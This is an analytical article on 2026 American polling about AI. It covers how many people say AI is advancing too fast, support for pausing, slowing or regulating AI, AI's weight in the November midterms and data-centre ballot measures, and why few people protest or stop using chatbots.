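The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was about the same in October as in the spring. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February. The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 65% by the start of June, according to YouGov (2026). The AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published in October found 64%.

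The drop from 71% to 65% happened within a few weeks in polls by the same pollster, and it had no obvious cause. It was twice as large as the rise that Reuters and Ipsos found in September, so neither change is strong evidence that opinion shifted.

The overall figure held steady, but Republican opinion may have changed. In YouGov's poll, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In another pollster's October poll, about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats did. Trump called the warnings a hoax between the two polls, and Republican voters may have followed him. But the pollsters recruit people differently and their questions were not identical, which could explain part of the apparent drop among Republicans.

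If Republicans did follow Trump, the warnings may have worried some people and reassured others, who saw them as an attack on the president's policy. The poll totals would then barely change. To find out, a pollster would need to question the same people before and after the warnings, as the Annenberg researchers did about data centres.

Concern about AI lasted into November. ABC News and the Washington Post found in the second week of October that 57% of adults called AI bad for society. In exit polls on 3 November, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi said AI would hurt society, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The questions and groups differed, but these results don't suggest that concern faded after September.

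### Pause, slow down or continue?

Most Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but the size of the majority depends on which alternative the pollster offers. The first two polls in the table took place well before the warnings.

| Poll | Choice | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, published May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right first time, or quickly and accept mistakes | 77% | 23% |
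| Fox News, published December 2025 | Develop it carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development, or continue | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | Would slowing down be a good thing or a bad thing? | 55% | 13% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | Is it more important that AI is safe and responsible, or that the US stays ahead? | 73% | 23% |
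| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | Four options for what companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated | 23% gave another answer or none |

The result in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) matches the combined total for slowing and stopping in Quinnipiac's poll 16 months later. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters wanted care even when the alternative was staying ahead of China. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results make it hard to argue that the September warnings created the demand for caution.

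The wording of such questions makes caution attractive, since few people would choose mistakes over getting something right or object to AI being "safe and responsible". The questions are also vague about the downsides of caution. Axios and Harris mentioned delays to breakthroughs, but no pollster asked whether people would accept a slower pace if it delayed a particular cancer drug by five years.

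Politico's question found the weakest support for caution, at 48% to 31%, which is short of a majority. It asked about a pause, which is a bigger step than slowing down, and people who wanted something in between had to choose a side or say they didn't know. According to SmarterArticles, the pause option also gave a reason, that AI was already "good enough", which some people who feared AI may not have believed.

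Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 58% of 2024 Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against, although the president had rejected the warnings that week. Among Trump voters 16% said they didn't know, as did 13% of Harris voters, compared with 22% of the whole sample. People who had voted for neither candidate, many of whom presumably don't vote at all, must therefore have been much less sure.

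When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, fewer people wanted to stop, even though the stop it described was temporary. CBS News also concluded in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A newspaper could therefore use polls from the same two weeks to report that nearly half of Americans wanted to halt AI, that three in ten did, or that Americans didn't want to stop it.

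People agree much more about rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. One reason may be that few Americans want the companies to regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3% had a lot, even though several of those leaders had just asked for a slower pace.

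In an ABC News/Washington Post poll, about half of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The parties had been roughly level in April. Democrats gained their small lead while the president's party was losing support in general, so the warnings may have had little to do with it.

### AI beside prices, health care and war

Someone can want AI regulated and still vote entirely on the price of groceries. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. They measure it in several ways, which give very different results for AI.

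Pew asks people to rate each issue separately. It surveyed 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, from 28 September to 4 October (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). The table covers seven of the 16 issues and shows the share of registered voters who called each one very important to their midterm vote, as reported in Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

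| Issue | All voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| The future of democracy | 73% | 69% | 85% |
| Health care | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Abortion | 46% | 43% | 49% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

AI ranked eleventh, but it was close to abortion and gun policy, which have shaped American elections for decades. Among Democrats it was level with immigration. Four years earlier, few voters had an opinion about AI.

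Gallup asked a stricter question: which issues were extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war in Iran led the list, and that AI and data centres came tenth out of 11. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, 50% of voters called the economy extremely important, compared with about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change, which came last. AI's share must therefore have been between 29% and about 40%.

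Very few voters choose AI when they can name only one issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including health care and AI.

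Yet exit polls found that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, because voters can have many major factors but only one top issue. The exit polls probably overstate AI's importance, because it is easy to say yes to a pollster who has just mentioned AI. But the single-issue question understates it, because a voter who ranks AI fourth may still use it to choose between two candidates who sound alike on the economy.

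These figures were collected after the warnings, so they can't show whether voters had come to see AI as more important. The Argument's poll in early summer found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, but its question isn't comparable with the New York Times one. The best test would have been to ask the same question in August and October.

### Did AI decide any votes in November?

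Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Hashim (2026), the editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, said much the same. Their agreement is reassuring because Hashim welcomed the prospect of strong AI laws and Cato feared it.

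The AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, suggests a simpler explanation for the result. According to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026), about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those backed a Democrat for the House. Those Democratic voters made up just over half of all voters, enough to win most races without AI as an issue. More than half of voters also called government corruption crucial to their vote.

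In the Politico report *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) take the opposite view, describing the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning on unease about data centres. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. Alex Bores, whom the industry had helped to defeat in a primary, called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

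These examples are weak evidence because Democrats won in so many places, whatever they talked about. Candidates who attacked data centres might have done just as well if they had talked only about inflation. Bores also has an obvious reason to want the theory to be true.

The exit polls have a similar problem. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, and says this opposition benefited the party. But large majorities opposed data centres and Democrats won easily, so many opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had not affected anyone's vote. Most Republicans also opposed data centres but still voted mainly for their own party, so for them, at least, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

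Ohio could provide a better test. More than 30 local measures to restrict data centres passed nationwide, 21 of them in Ohio. Researchers could compare turnout and Brown's share of the vote in places with a measure on the ballot and in similar places nearby without one. They would need to allow for each place's past votes, since people in a town that organises a ballot measure are probably angrier to begin with.

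The ballot measures on data centres, which ranged from bans to rules requiring approval for new sites, are the clearest case of concern about AI turning into votes. But people oppose data centres mainly because of their effects on water, the environment and local resources, and opposition was rising quickly months before Coxon resigned. Organisers also usually have to file local measures well before election day, so most of these campaigns probably started before September.

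It also helped that voters had something specific to decide. An Ohio voter who disliked a planned data centre could vote to restrict it, but nobody could vote on superintelligence, and in most races neither candidate made it a central issue. Politicians still have some reason to pay attention. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters said they disliked leaders who support data centres near them, and 8% said they liked such leaders. Among Republicans, the figures were 44% and 14%.

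The warnings may affect Congress more than they affected voters, most of whom shared the concern but few of whom voted on it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it.

### Marches and chatbots

The blog SmarterArticles argues that the public did nothing in response to the warnings. If most Americans really believed that AI might destroy humanity, it argues, they would be marching, boycotting products and pressing Congress. Its main example is a march of about 300 people through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety.

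The small number shows that few people were willing to march before September. But the march took place in Britain more than six months before the warnings, so it can't show how Americans responded to them. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said each of the group's protests was bigger than the last. A march in London that autumn would have been a much better comparison.

The blog also says that beliefs people truly hold produce lobbying, party platforms and campaign groups with paid staff. The AI safety movement already has lobbying and paid campaign staff, through groups such as ControlAI and Public First Action. It lacks large numbers of people who give their own time or money.

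People also keep using chatbots. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported rising use and souring views in March, and Pew's surveys show the same combination. In February, 38% of employed adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for tasks at work. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, 53% of adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

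These surveys came before the warnings, so they can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription in September. They found that use kept growing even as concern grew, and there is little reason to expect one month of news to change that.

SmarterArticles takes this as a sign that the belief is shallow. It probably is for some people, since many of those 53% chose "somewhat likely" and may never have thought about the question. But people can use a chatbot and still sincerely fear what AI could become. A man who thinks superintelligence might kill his children doesn't make them safer by giving up chatbots, and his employer may expect him to use them. Only a government or an agreement between companies could do much about the danger he fears, which may be why many people want regulation but few stop using chatbots.
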